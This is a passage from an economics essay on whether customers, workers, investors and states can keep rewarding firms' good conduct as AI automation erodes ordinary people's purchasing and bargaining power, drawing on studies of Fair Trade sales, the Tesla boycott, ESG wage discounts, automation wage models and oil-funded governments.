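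The coffee stores probably had unusually favorable conditions too. Median household income in their neighborhoods was about $64,000 in the 2000 census, and more than a quarter of residents had graduate degrees. Fair Trade certification also adds so little to the retail cost of coffee that American retailers often charge no more for certified coffee. A 10% increase in sales can justify a cost that small, but it might not justify a year's full pay for every displaced worker.

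Alder would also have to persuade customers that it was keeping its promises. They cannot tell from the taste of food whether the farmer received a fair price, or from an on-time delivery how the warehouse treated the people it laid off. An independent certifier can give them this information, as Fair Trade does. Without one, Brook could make the same claims at almost no cost and take some of the customers who wanted to reward Alder.

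### When customers leave

Customers can impose a much larger penalty on conduct that angers them. The electric carmaker Tesla is a recent example, although its customers objected mainly to the politics of its chief executive, Elon Musk, rather than to how the company treated people. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, dismissed many of its employees and loosened its rules on extremist content. He later gave about $300 million to Republican campaigns and led the Trump administration's effort to cut government spending. In NBC polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025.

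In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, four Yale economists (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many sales Tesla lost because of this. They used monthly vehicle registrations in each American county from March 2020 to April 2025. Before Musk bought Twitter, Tesla sales had been growing faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones. Soon afterwards the pattern reversed, while sales of other electric and hybrid cars continued to grow faster in Democratic counties.

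To estimate the loss, the economists first assumed that the earlier trend would have continued, which gave about 1.02 million lost sales. They then compared Tesla with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties, which gave about 1.26 million. By these estimates, Tesla's American sales between October 2022 and April 2025 would have been 67% to 83% higher without the backlash. Under the first method, rival manufacturers gained almost exactly as many sales as Tesla lost.

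These figures are uncertain. The working paper had not been peer-reviewed, and Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) reported that industry analysts were skeptical of such a large effect. The first method depends on a trend continuing for two and a half years. The second assumes that anything besides Musk that changed Tesla's appeal relative to its rivals affected Democrats and Republicans equally. If new models from other companies appealed especially to Democrats, the method would wrongly attribute to Musk some of the sales Tesla lost to them. But even a third of the estimated loss would be larger than the gain from a Fair Trade label.

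Tesla's customers could also easily punish it, because they could buy a similar car from someone else and hardly needed an investigation to learn what Musk had done. Republicans did not make up for the loss, even though the share with a positive view of Musk rose from 30% to 75%. Gillingham and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people reject a product over something they dislike more readily than they adopt one over something they like. If this holds more widely, Alder may benefit more from customers who leave Brook than from those who seek Alder out.

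Even a loss on this scale might not restrain Brook. The earlier calculation based on Mohseni's model gave an expected loss of 18%, assuming that everyone would leave Brook if its misconduct were exposed. If only 45% of those customers left, the upper end of Tesla's estimated loss, the expected loss would be about 8%, less than the 10% that a decent firm gives up. Brook would then outgrow the decent firm even before automation had taken away anyone's purchasing power. With the same 45% leaving, near-certain exposure would raise the expected loss to 27%, so the likelihood of exposure matters at least as much as the strength of customers' reactions.

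### Lower pay for an admired employer

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) tested whether workers would accept less pay from a socially responsible employer. It used two online labor markets, where the workers did not know they were in an experiment. On the first, Amazon Mechanical Turk, a fictitious company offered a one-minute task interpreting images. A randomly chosen group of workers read about the company's charitable giving. All the workers then stated which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept. They knew they would get the job only if they had agreed to the amount later offered, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

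Among the 434 workers in the final sample, those who had read about the charity asked for an average of 14.0 cents, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. This difference of about 12% was only marginally significant. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect approval ratings from past employers. When they had not read about the charity, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers. Reading about it reduced that difference by about 6 cents.

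In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised larger data-entry jobs on the freelance site Elance. Some applicants read that the company aimed to benefit the community and the environment. Their bids averaged $73, 44% less than the $131 average for the rest. However, only 79 people took part, and a few very high bids strongly affected the result. Leaving out the most extreme bids and adjusting for differences between applicants reduced the gap to about $28–$33. The message also promised customers excellent service, which could have influenced some bids.

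In the Elance experiment, workers responded to a statement of good intentions that did not commit the company to any expense, so Brook could have posted the same message. Burbano also found signs that workers were thinking partly of themselves. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, those who took the charity as a sign that the employer treated its workers well asked for almost 4 cents less than others who had read the same message. A freelancer who fears not being paid may value a generous employer without caring about the charity. That part of the premium could disappear if workers had a more direct way to check whether an employer paid its bills.

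### Evidence from Swedish wages

Experiments with short online jobs don't show whether people would accept lower pay for years at a time. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, looked for such a discount in records covering the entire Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate 95 sectors by environmental sustainability, then compared pay in the top fifth with pay elsewhere. Their main analysis covered men, because military enlistment tests provided unusually detailed measures of their skills.

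In Sweden, men in the sectors that survey respondents rated most sustainable earned about 8% less than similar men in the same detailed occupation and year. For men who worked in both kinds of sector at different times, the gap was about 5%. Across samples and methods, it ranged from roughly 5% to 10%. The respondents were young, mostly lived outside Sweden and gave their ratings after the wage data ended, so they may not have shared the workers' views. But measuring sustainability by greenhouse gas emissions instead produced a similar gap of 6% to 7%.

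Shorter hours and better career prospects do not appear to explain why sustainable sectors pay less. Krueger and colleagues found no evidence that people in these sectors worked fewer hours, and their pay did not grow fast enough to close the gap, which was still meaningful after more than ten years in the job. They also found that, within the same narrow industry, workers at firms with the best environmental ratings earned about 4% less than their peers. Firms also paid more in years when they received bad press about their environmental, social or governance record.

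No experimenter assigned these workers to their employers, so an unmeasured feature of the jobs could still explain part of the gap. Such a feature is less likely to explain all of it, because the pattern repeats across sectors, firms and years. The comparison of firms within an industry most resembles the one between Alder and Brook. A 4% discount on Alder's $30 million wage bill would add 1.2 points to its growth, twice the amount assumed for workers in the original example. However, the study excluded labor practices from its main measure of good conduct because they include pay. It shows that workers may accept lower wages for the environment, but not whether they would do so for people their employer had replaced.

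### Whether workers pay for the good treatment of others

*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in Brazil that separated these kinds of conduct. The researchers worked with Catho, Latin America's largest job-matching platform. Job seekers rated artificial job postings, knowing that Catho would use their ratings to match them with real vacancies. The researchers randomly varied the pay, the benefits and whether the posting mentioned good environmental, social or governance (ESG) practices.

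On average, the job seekers valued a favorable ESG signal at about 10% of wages, which was about as much as a private pension plan and about 60% as much as being allowed to work from home. They responded most strongly to environmental practices and to certification as a B Corp, a label for companies that meet certain social and environmental standards. Social practices alone had no statistically significant effect on average.

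That last result matters most for Alder, because its promises are social. The average effect may have been insignificant because some job seekers valued the social practices while others disliked them, or because the postings described nothing as substantial as a year of paid retraining. Tully and Winer's respondents, by contrast, were willing to pay more for products that helped people than for those that helped the environment. Both results could hold if people behave differently as shoppers and as workers, or if they say they care more about other people than their choices suggest. Either way, it would be risky to use the environmental discount as an estimate of the reward for human-centered conduct.

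The preference also varied widely between groups. In the researchers' model of the Brazilian labor market, skilled workers valued ESG as much as a 16% pay rise, and unskilled workers as much as a 1.4% rise. Skilled workers make up about 20% of the workforce, according to Chicago Booth's *Skilled Workers Prefer Environmentally Conscious Companies*. Weighted by each group's share of the workforce, these estimates imply that the average worker would accept about 4% less pay for ESG, compared with an average of 10% in the experiment.

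The table applies several of the estimated discounts to Alder's $30 million wage bill, assuming that every worker accepts the same discount and that Alder can capture all of it.

| Evidence | Conduct that workers valued | Lower pay accepted | Growth for Alder, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano, Mechanical Turk | Charitable giving | 12% | 3.6 |
| Krueger and colleagues, full range | Environmental record of the sector | 5–10% | 1.5–3.0 |
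| Krueger and colleagues, firms in one industry | Environmental record of the firm | 4% | 1.2 |
| Colonnelli and colleagues, skilled | ESG practices | 14% | 4.2 |
| Colonnelli and colleagues, unskilled | ESG practices | 1.4% | 0.4 |

Most of these discounts would cover most or all of Alder's 1.5-point tax if its promises earned the same response as environmental conduct. But the contribution could be close to zero if workers responded to those promises as the Brazilian job seekers did to social practices. The evidence therefore supports a substantial premium for some kinds of good conduct, though the size of Alder's premium is very uncertain.

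Survey answers suggest that employers have several reasons to behave well. Colonnelli and colleagues surveyed 1,067 Brazilian firms, and 27% named attracting and keeping talent as a main benefit of ESG practices, while 53% mentioned their reputation and 59% mentioned agreement with the firm's values. Firms have an obvious reason to emphasize their values, but the answers are at least consistent with some owners behaving well for reasons beyond cheaper labor.

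### What investors add

Investors who care about good conduct can reward it by accepting a lower return. Suppose investors expect a share to pay $5 a year indefinitely. An investor who wants a 5% return will pay $100 for it. One who accepts 4.5% from a company they admire will pay about $111, so the company raises more money from each share it sells. If all of Alder's $100 million of capital cost half a percentage point less, Alder would save $500,000 a year and grow 0.5 percentage points faster.

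Researchers have found signs of such preferences, mostly for environmental conduct. Colonnelli and colleagues cite several studies in which investors considered ESG practices, partly for non-financial reasons. But investors may also accept a lower return because they consider a company safer. Krueger and colleagues note that a cleaner company may face less climate risk, which would make it cheaper to finance even if no investor cared about the climate. The legitimacy premium includes only the part of the reduction in return that comes from investors' approval.

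High shareholder returns at well-behaved companies can also be mistaken for investors rewarding good treatment. Krueger and colleagues cite research by Alex Edmans, a finance professor, which found that companies with more satisfied employees had higher returns after adjusting for risk and more often exceeded expected earnings. If investors had been paying extra for the shares, their later returns would have been lower. The results fit better with investors having underestimated how profitable satisfied employees would be.

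Good treatment that pays for itself in this way is not part of the values tax. Alder would not need investors willing to accept less money until machines did the work and satisfied employees no longer brought in extra profit.

More generally, companies with good sustainability records tend to perform better financially. The link is stronger for profits and other accounting measures than for measures based on share prices. It is hard to tell how much good conduct contributes to this link, because profitable companies can also better afford to behave well. None of these findings shows how much less a company pays for capital when it treats powerless people well. Zero may therefore be too low for the investors' contribution in Alder's example, but it is hard to find a better number.

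### Whether payers with more market power pay more

The people who rewarded good conduct most were often those with the most choice. Buyers of expensive coffee paid extra for it, but buyers of the cheaper blend did not. The most highly rated online workers gave up more pay for it than the rest, and skilled Brazilians valued ESG about ten times as much as unskilled Brazilians. One explanation is that people can act on their principles only when they have money to spare and other jobs to choose from. If so, a loss of bargaining power would also reduce willingness to pay, and the premium would shrink faster than in Alder's example.

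Another explanation is that these groups have different values. In Brazil, the preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal job seekers. Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues report in *ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity* that opinions about ESG differed more between social groups than opinions about any other non-wage benefit. A skilled worker who lost her bargaining power might keep the values that came with her education or politics. She would then still be willing to reward Alder, but she would control less of what it needs.

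In Sweden, the pay gap between more and less sustainable sectors was about the same for workers who switched sectors around mass layoffs as for other workers who switched. Many of those who switched around layoffs presumably had less choice than people who moved voluntarily, so the lower pay in more sustainable sectors does not seem to depend on workers having time to look for a new job. This is only a rough test, because laid-off workers still had skills that other employers wanted, which might not be true of people whose whole occupation had been automated.

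Even if the percentage discount stays the same, its dollar value depends on how much Alder spends on each kind of worker. Suppose Alder pays $15 million a year to skilled workers, who accept 14% less, and $15 million to unskilled workers, who accept 1.4% less. The discounts are worth $2.1 million and $210,000 a year. If machines replace all the unskilled workers, Alder's wage bill falls by half, but it keeps 91% of this part of the premium. If machines replace all the skilled workers instead, it keeps only 9%. The order in which AI replaces people may therefore matter more to Alder than the number of jobs it replaces.

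AI developers are an important case because they rely on highly skilled staff, who seem the most willing to give up pay for an employer they respect. These employees could help a developer afford careful conduct by turning down better-paid jobs at less careful rivals. Automating AI research would reduce this leverage, as Drago and Laine expect. Customers may provide a weaker check. People can distrust an AI company but keep using its product because it works better than the alternatives or because their employer chose it, so rising use does not imply approval.

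A company's values can also attract some customers, workers and investors and repel others. Several large American companies reduced their ESG commitments around the start of 2025, while others, including Costco and Microsoft, reaffirmed theirs (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?*, 2025). When people disagree about what counts as good conduct, the premium depends on whose money and skills a company needs most. A change in who has leverage could change which conduct is rewarded, even if the total reward stayed the same.

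Better data could separate people's willingness to pay for good conduct from their leverage. Researchers could show job seekers the same postings before and after local demand for their skills falls, randomly varying how the employer treats displaced workers. If the job seekers still accepted the same reduction in pay to work for an employer that treats those workers well, their willingness would have survived a loss of choice. A similar experiment with shoppers could test labels about the treatment of workers in towns with many competing stores and in towns with only one. The labels would need to describe a commitment as expensive as Alder's, because shoppers' responses to cheap promises are weak evidence of whether they would pay for expensive ones.

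Researchers could also follow firms as they automate. They could combine pay records like Sweden's with data on each firm's use of AI to see whether the wage discount shrinks in percentage terms or merely applies to fewer wages. They could also study contracts between companies to see whether business customers pay anything for a supplier's good conduct once households buy a smaller share of its output. The most direct test would be whether firms break their promises to workers or customers they no longer need, and how soon they do so compared with similar firms that still need theirs.

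## Whether automation removes the purchasing and bargaining power of ordinary people

Most of the people in those studies had wages to spend or a choice of employers. Whether customers and workers can keep rewarding firms like Alder depends on how automation affects wages and the choice of employers. Economists have modeled this in detail and reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about what work machines will leave to people.

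### How wages could rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, and machines can do more of them as AI improves. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work people still do, but it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of each extra worker.

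Suppose there are ten units of capital for each unit of labor, and a unit of either does the same amount of any task that machines can do. Let *f* be the fraction of tasks that machines can do. With a moderate value for how easily one task can replace another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), Korinek and Suh's equations reduce to

> output = 1 / (*f*²/10 + (1 − *f*)²)
>
> wage = (output × (1 − *f*))²

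These formulas hold until *f* reaches 10/11, or about 91%.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages more than quadruple and then lose all of that gain, while output never falls. When machines can do 90% of tasks, each remaining human task has five times as many workers as at 50%. Beyond 91%, so few tasks require a person that some people do the same tasks as machines, and a unit of labor earns only what a unit of capital earns. Wages fall even more abruptly in one of Korinek and Suh's own illustrations, where tasks are harder to substitute for one another. There, wages climb until machines can do about four fifths of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85%.

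Investment can delay or reverse the fall, because more machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Labor stays scarce as long as the amount of capital per unit of labor exceeds *f*/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of tasks machines can do. This threshold is 9 units when machines can do 90% of tasks and 99 units when they can do 99%. Once machines can do every task, no amount of capital keeps labor scarce.

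Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race between automation and investment. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages rise forever. If machines can do every task within 20 years, or within five, wages collapse before the last task is automated. In the fourth version, AI takes over a large block of work quickly but leaves a long tail of harder tasks, so wages collapse and later recover as investment catches up. People could also keep labor scarce by reserving enough jobs for themselves, such as judge and priest.

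Wages can collapse well before workers lose their collective leverage. Korinek and Suh's equations imply that if everyone stopped working while even 1% of tasks still needed a person, output would fall to zero. With full automation and ten units of capital, the same strike would cut output from 11 to 10, a loss of about 9%. In Mohseni's terms, the owners' independence would jump from 0 to about 0.91 when machines became able to do the last task. Until then, workers could use their leverage only by acting together, like the drivers who needed a union.

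### When people keep their jobs but nobody needs them

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy in which computing can do all economically valuable work. It distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. In the model, machines take over all the bottleneck work as computing expands, but some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

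Wages in this economy approach the value of the computing needed to do the same work. Suppose an hour of bookkeeping takes 100 units of computing, and each unit could earn $0.30 in its next best use. An employer would not pay a bookkeeper more than $30 an hour, because using computing instead would cost $30. If bookkeepers charged less, employers would hire them to free up computing for other uses, and competition for bookkeepers would raise their pay toward $30.

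Labor's share of income can approach zero without wages falling. If everyone's work together is worth 100 units of computing and the economy has another 100 units, workers receive half of all income. If computing grows to 9,900 units, they receive 1%, even if each earns as much as before.

People could therefore have jobs and money to spend but very little leverage, and employment figures alone would not show that they had lost it. Restrepo suggests in the paper (quoted in Fortune, 2026) that much of today's work "may never be automated" because it isn't essential for growth. A strike by people doing that work would inconvenience their customers but would not hold up the economy.

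### New work for people

The most optimistic of these models relies on new kinds of work. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2018), firms can invest in automating existing tasks or in creating new ones that people do better than machines. Automation reduces employment and the labor share, and may reduce wages, while new tasks have the opposite effects.

The balance between automation and the creation of new tasks partly corrects itself. When machines take over a task, the workers they displace become cheaper to hire relative to what they produce. This makes it less profitable to automate the next task and more profitable to invent one that uses people. The economy can then keep growing with a stable labor share. But if machines remain cheap enough relative to wages, every task in the same model is eventually automated. In a brief on this work, Acemoglu and Restrepo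 say there is "no guarantee" that the balancing force is strong enough.

Korinek and Suh question whether new jobs would involve new kinds of activity. Writing prompts for an AI system is a new job, for example, but it consists of older activities such as deciding what one wants, reading a result and judging whether to try again. A machine that could already do each of these could do the new job as soon as the job existed.

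Which model is right depends on whether people will always do some essential work more cost-effectively than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo's stable path requires such work to keep appearing, and in Korinek and Suh's model wages rise only if there is enough of it. Restrepo assumes that computing can eventually do all essential work. His result also shows that keeping some jobs isn't enough, because those jobs may add little to growth. New occupations have long replaced old ones, which supports the optimistic assumption, but the machines involved could each do only a narrow range of tasks.

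### Why firms may automate away their own customers

Employers may keep automating even though workers who lose their wages also stop shopping. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains that a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose Alder and Brook are the only two firms in a region, and each has 100 workers earning $1,000 a week. The workers spend 80% of their pay on the two firms' services, split equally. AI can do each job for $400 a week, so a firm that replaces all its workers saves $60,000 a week. If those workers find no other income, weekly spending in the region falls by $80,000, and each firm loses $40,000 in revenue. The table shows the change in each firm's weekly profit.

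| | Brook keeps its workers | Brook replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps its workers | Alder 0, Brook 0 | Alder −$40,000, Brook +$20,000 |
| Alder replaces them | Alder +$20,000, Brook −$40,000 | Alder −$20,000, Brook −$20,000 |

Each firm is $20,000 better off replacing its workers, whatever the other firm does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if neither had. An informal agreement would not hold, because either firm would gain by breaking it. This happens when the saving from each lost job ($600) is smaller than the spending that disappears with it ($800) but larger than one firm's share of that loss ($400). More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears less of the loss. With ten equal firms, each would bear only $80. A single firm that owned the whole market would bear all $800, so it would keep its workers.

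Alder's retraining program has the same problem. While Alder pays a displaced worker $1,000 a week, the worker spends $400 of it at Alder and $400 at Brook, so Alder is funding its rival's sales as well as its own. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly prove that each firm does best by sharing none of its profit with its workers.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also compare several policies. A universal basic income would raise everyone's spending but would not change how much a firm gains from replacing one more worker. Giving workers company shares would return some of the profits to customers, which would reduce the excess automation but not eliminate it. In the example, a tax of a little over $200 a week on each automated job would stop both firms from automating. They recommend setting the tax equal to the loss each firm imposes on others, which is $400 here.

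The example exaggerates the share of pay that workers spend in their own industry. If logistics workers spent 2% of their wages on logistics, each layoff would cost the industry $20 in sales and save it $600, so the firms would gain even if they all automated together. The trap therefore describes a whole economy better than a single industry. Cheaper AI can also end the dilemma without helping workers. If AI did each job for $100, the saving of $900 would exceed the lost spending, and both firms would profit from replacing everyone.

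If displaced workers found jobs that paid better than their old ones, layoffs would add to demand, and firms would automate more slowly than would be best for them as a group. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this possible but unlikely in the near term, because workers in past waves of layoffs suffered large and lasting losses of income.

In the simplest version of the model, the owners of firms spend nothing in the market where they sell. If they spent their profits on yachts or data centers, demand would move to other firms. Drago and Laine describe an automated economy where demand shifts in this way. In some ways this is worse for ordinary customers than a slump, because a slump would give firms a reason to want people's purchasing power restored.

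### What a firm loses when households leave

People's absolute purchasing power can rise while their share of demand falls, as with relative disempowerment. A firm comparing its growth with a rival's has more reason to track people's share of demand than their absolute purchasing power.

Suppose Alder sells $60 million of services to households and $40 million to businesses. Years later it sells $180 million to households and $1,620 million to businesses. Households have tripled their spending, but their share of sales has fallen from 60% to 10%.

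The larger dollar amount still matters when good conduct has a fixed cost. If households pay a 1.5% premium for Alder's good conduct, that premium was $0.9 million at first and is $2.7 million now. It would easily cover a retraining program that still cost $0.9 million. An appeals desk whose cost grew with total sales would now cost $16.2 million, up from $0.9 million, which is far more than the premium.

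Alder could respond by offering human review only to households. Firms that sell mostly to the public, such as grocers, would stay under much the same pressure as today. The premium might therefore survive in businesses that serve people directly, while those businesses became a smaller share of the economy.

### Labor's share of income

American workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to official figures in *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (The Tribune, 2026). The average for the decade was about 55.6% (UA.News, *Labor’s share of US output falls to record 52.8%*, 2026). Initial reports put the second-quarter share as low as 52.8%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics must have since revised that figure upward, so changes of a few tenths of a point mean little.

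In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation and output per hour rose by 2.1%, so workers could buy a little more but received a smaller share of what they produced. The gain in pay is recent, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported that real hourly pay fell by 0.1% in the year to the second quarter.

It is too early to attribute the decline to AI. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes decades of decline to weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent contributor. The effect on the premium so far would be small. If the workers' 30% share of what Alder needs fell in proportion to the labor share's fall from its average for the decade, it would be 28.6%, and their contribution to Alder's growth would drop from 0.60 to 0.57 percentage points a year.

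A slow decline in the labor share now does not rule out a rapid one later. In the wage table above, the share falls by only 9 points as machines learn the first half of tasks, but by 54 points as they go from 70% to 90%.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of a change in hiring is among people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 is 0.81), compared with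 15% lower in July 2025.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and they did not noticeably change base pay. The declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly assists the worker. Employment grew by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

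Some economists doubt that AI is the reason young graduates are struggling to find work. David Deming of Harvard told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, The Daily Upside reports. Managers find it harder to train beginners remotely, so they have a reason to hire experienced people instead. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

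Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they account for remote work or leave out technology firms. It kept widening into 2026, and remote work doesn't obviously explain why it is largest where AI does tasks outright. But the gap shrinks when they account for the education that different occupations require, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The two studies measure different things, so remote work could explain much of the rise in graduates' unemployment while AI explains part of the shift between occupations.

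If AI is part of the cause, some of the workers who would give up more pay for an employer's good conduct may now be less able to do it. In the Brazilian study, skilled workers gave up far more pay for good conduct than unskilled workers did, and many young people in exposed occupations are on their way to becoming skilled workers. Graduates with fewer job offers find it harder to turn one down on principle, though experienced staff still seem able to.

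Individual companies have made much deeper cuts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 workers in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Executives may prefer that explanation to admitting they hired too many people. In September 2026, 3.4 million Americans quit their jobs, according to The Tribune, while employers laid off 1.6 million. People seldom quit without somewhere better to go, so many workers could still leave an employer they disliked.

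### Who does the spending

Consumer spending has become more concentrated among the well-off. Moody's Analytics estimates that the top tenth of American households, which earn about $250,000 or more, accounted for 49.2% of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. Their share was about 36% three decades earlier, according to Protothema's *Η οικονομία του 10%* ("The 10% economy"), and roughly 43% in 2020, according to Mondaq's *The New Consumer Value Equation*.

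The other nine tenths' share of consumer spending therefore fell from about 64% to 51%. If total household spending stayed at about 70% of output, spending by these ordinary households fell by a fifth as a share of output, from about 45% to 36%. Most of this decline happened before AI could have had much effect on wages.

Shareholdings add to the concentration of purchasing power. Mondaq reports that people with the largest holdings are far more likely than others to say that rising asset values have improved their finances. In Pringle's *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (2026), Mark Zandi of Moody's warns that spending by the well-off depends on how long stock prices stay high. Households with few shares have little income from them to fall back on if they lose their wages.

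Alder might not suffer from this at first. Buyers of the more expensive coffee accepted a higher price for Fair Trade, while buyers of the cheaper blend did not, so a market with more wealthy customers could pay a larger premium for good conduct. But those customers would decide which conduct earned the premium. They would have more reason to reward a fair appeals desk, which their own accounts depend on, than a warehouse that offers its workers a year's retraining, which few of them will ever need.

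### Readings that would settle it

Household spending as a share of output is the most direct measure of customers' leverage. If it fell for many years while real household spending rose, people would be growing richer but losing leverage as customers, as in the Alder example. A fall lasting a year or two could come from a temporary burst of data center construction. If the share stayed near 70% and the bottom 90% of households kept their part of it, ordinary customers would not be losing leverage, whatever happened to wages.

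The labor share is harder to interpret because it was falling long before AI. A decline concentrated in the industries that use AI most would be better evidence of AI's effect than the national figure, and so would a hiring gap that spread from 22-year-olds to experienced workers and was followed by lower pay. On Acemoglu and Restrepo's stable path, the gap would instead close as young people moved into occupations that had barely existed a decade earlier and earned as much as they would have in the old ones.

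Restrepo's model suggests comparing pay for a kind of work with the cost of the computing that could do it. If pay began to follow that cost, employers would be treating workers and computing as interchangeable. If pay kept rising as the computing became cheaper, that would suggest people still offered something the machines did not.

Strikes could reveal leverage that wages don't reflect. Researchers could measure it by counting how many parcels still leave a heavily automated warehouse during a strike. If deliveries stop, even a small workforce on modest pay can make its employer bargain. If they continue almost as normal, any later concession probably owes more to customers or the law than to the workers' own leverage.

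## Whether states serve people they do not need

If a warehouse can keep shipping parcels during a strike, the law may be the only thing that still obliges its owner to treat the workers well. A government could make up for everything Alder loses when customers and workers lose their leverage, perhaps by giving Alder public contracts or refusing Brook a license. Officials who need votes have a reason to do this if voters want it. It is less clear that officials would keep answering to voters once the state no longer needed those voters to run.

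States have depended on their people for taxes, for soldiers and officials, and for peace, since a revolt can bring down a government. Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and colleagues, compare a state that AI has freed from these needs to one funded by oil revenue. Researchers have studied each kind of dependence separately, and their evidence only partly supports the comparison.

### Governments that live on oil

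The idea that taxes make governments accountable comes from the history of early modern Europe. Rulers who needed money for wars had to ask their subjects for it, and the subjects demanded a say in government in return. A government with oil revenue can avoid this bargain. It can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to ask how it spends their money, and it can buy support with jobs and favors.

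The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its fuel exports as a share of its economy. He then estimated how well those exports predicted the score five years later, allowing for the country's earlier score, income, religious makeup and membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, fuel exports were about 45% of the economy in the mid-1990s. That level of reliance on oil would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points.

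Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Farming employs far more people per dollar of exports, and the money usually goes to private sellers before the state can tax it. This difference is consistent with governments paying more attention to people whose work brings in the revenue.

Oil also did less harm in richer countries. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people with no oil began to export $10 billion of it a year.

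| Income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

This fits the experience of Norway, Britain and the United States, where large oil discoveries did no visible damage to democracy. But the pattern comes largely from the size of the economies. The new exports are worth $500 a person, which is about 38% of the poorest country's economy and about 6% of the richest one's, with the exports included in each total. Income from AI could make up a large part of the economy even in rich countries, so wealth might protect their democracies less against the effects of AI income than it did against those of oil.

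If oil does hold back democracy, taxes probably explain only a small part of its effect. Ross found that governments became more democratic if they raised more of their revenue by taxing incomes, profits, goods and services. But when he accounted for this, oil's estimated effect fell by only 17%, and the effect of taxes disappeared within two or three years. He considered this a crude test.

### Whether oil is really to blame

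Oil countries may differ from others in ways that Ross's main analysis missed. Researchers can remove the influence of lasting differences by comparing each country only with itself, for example Venezuela in years of high and low oil income. When Ross did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) took the same approach in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data going back to 1800. They plotted the history of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Greater resource wealth went with less democracy in only eight of them and with more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no general "resource curse".

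Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that a country's own past is a poor guide to how it would have developed without oil. Oil countries did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratized further and faster. Comparing oil countries only with their own pasts can therefore make oil look harmless to democracy even if it slowed democratization.

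Andersen and Ross also argued that data from before the 1970s are of little use for studying governments that depend on oil revenue. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. A few foreign companies controlled most of the world's oil trade and kept much of the profit. In the 1970s, governments seized these companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974.

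The effect on democracy appears soon after this change. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. The difference was fivefold when only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person were counted as oil countries. The effect remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time and accounted for worldwide changes from year to year.

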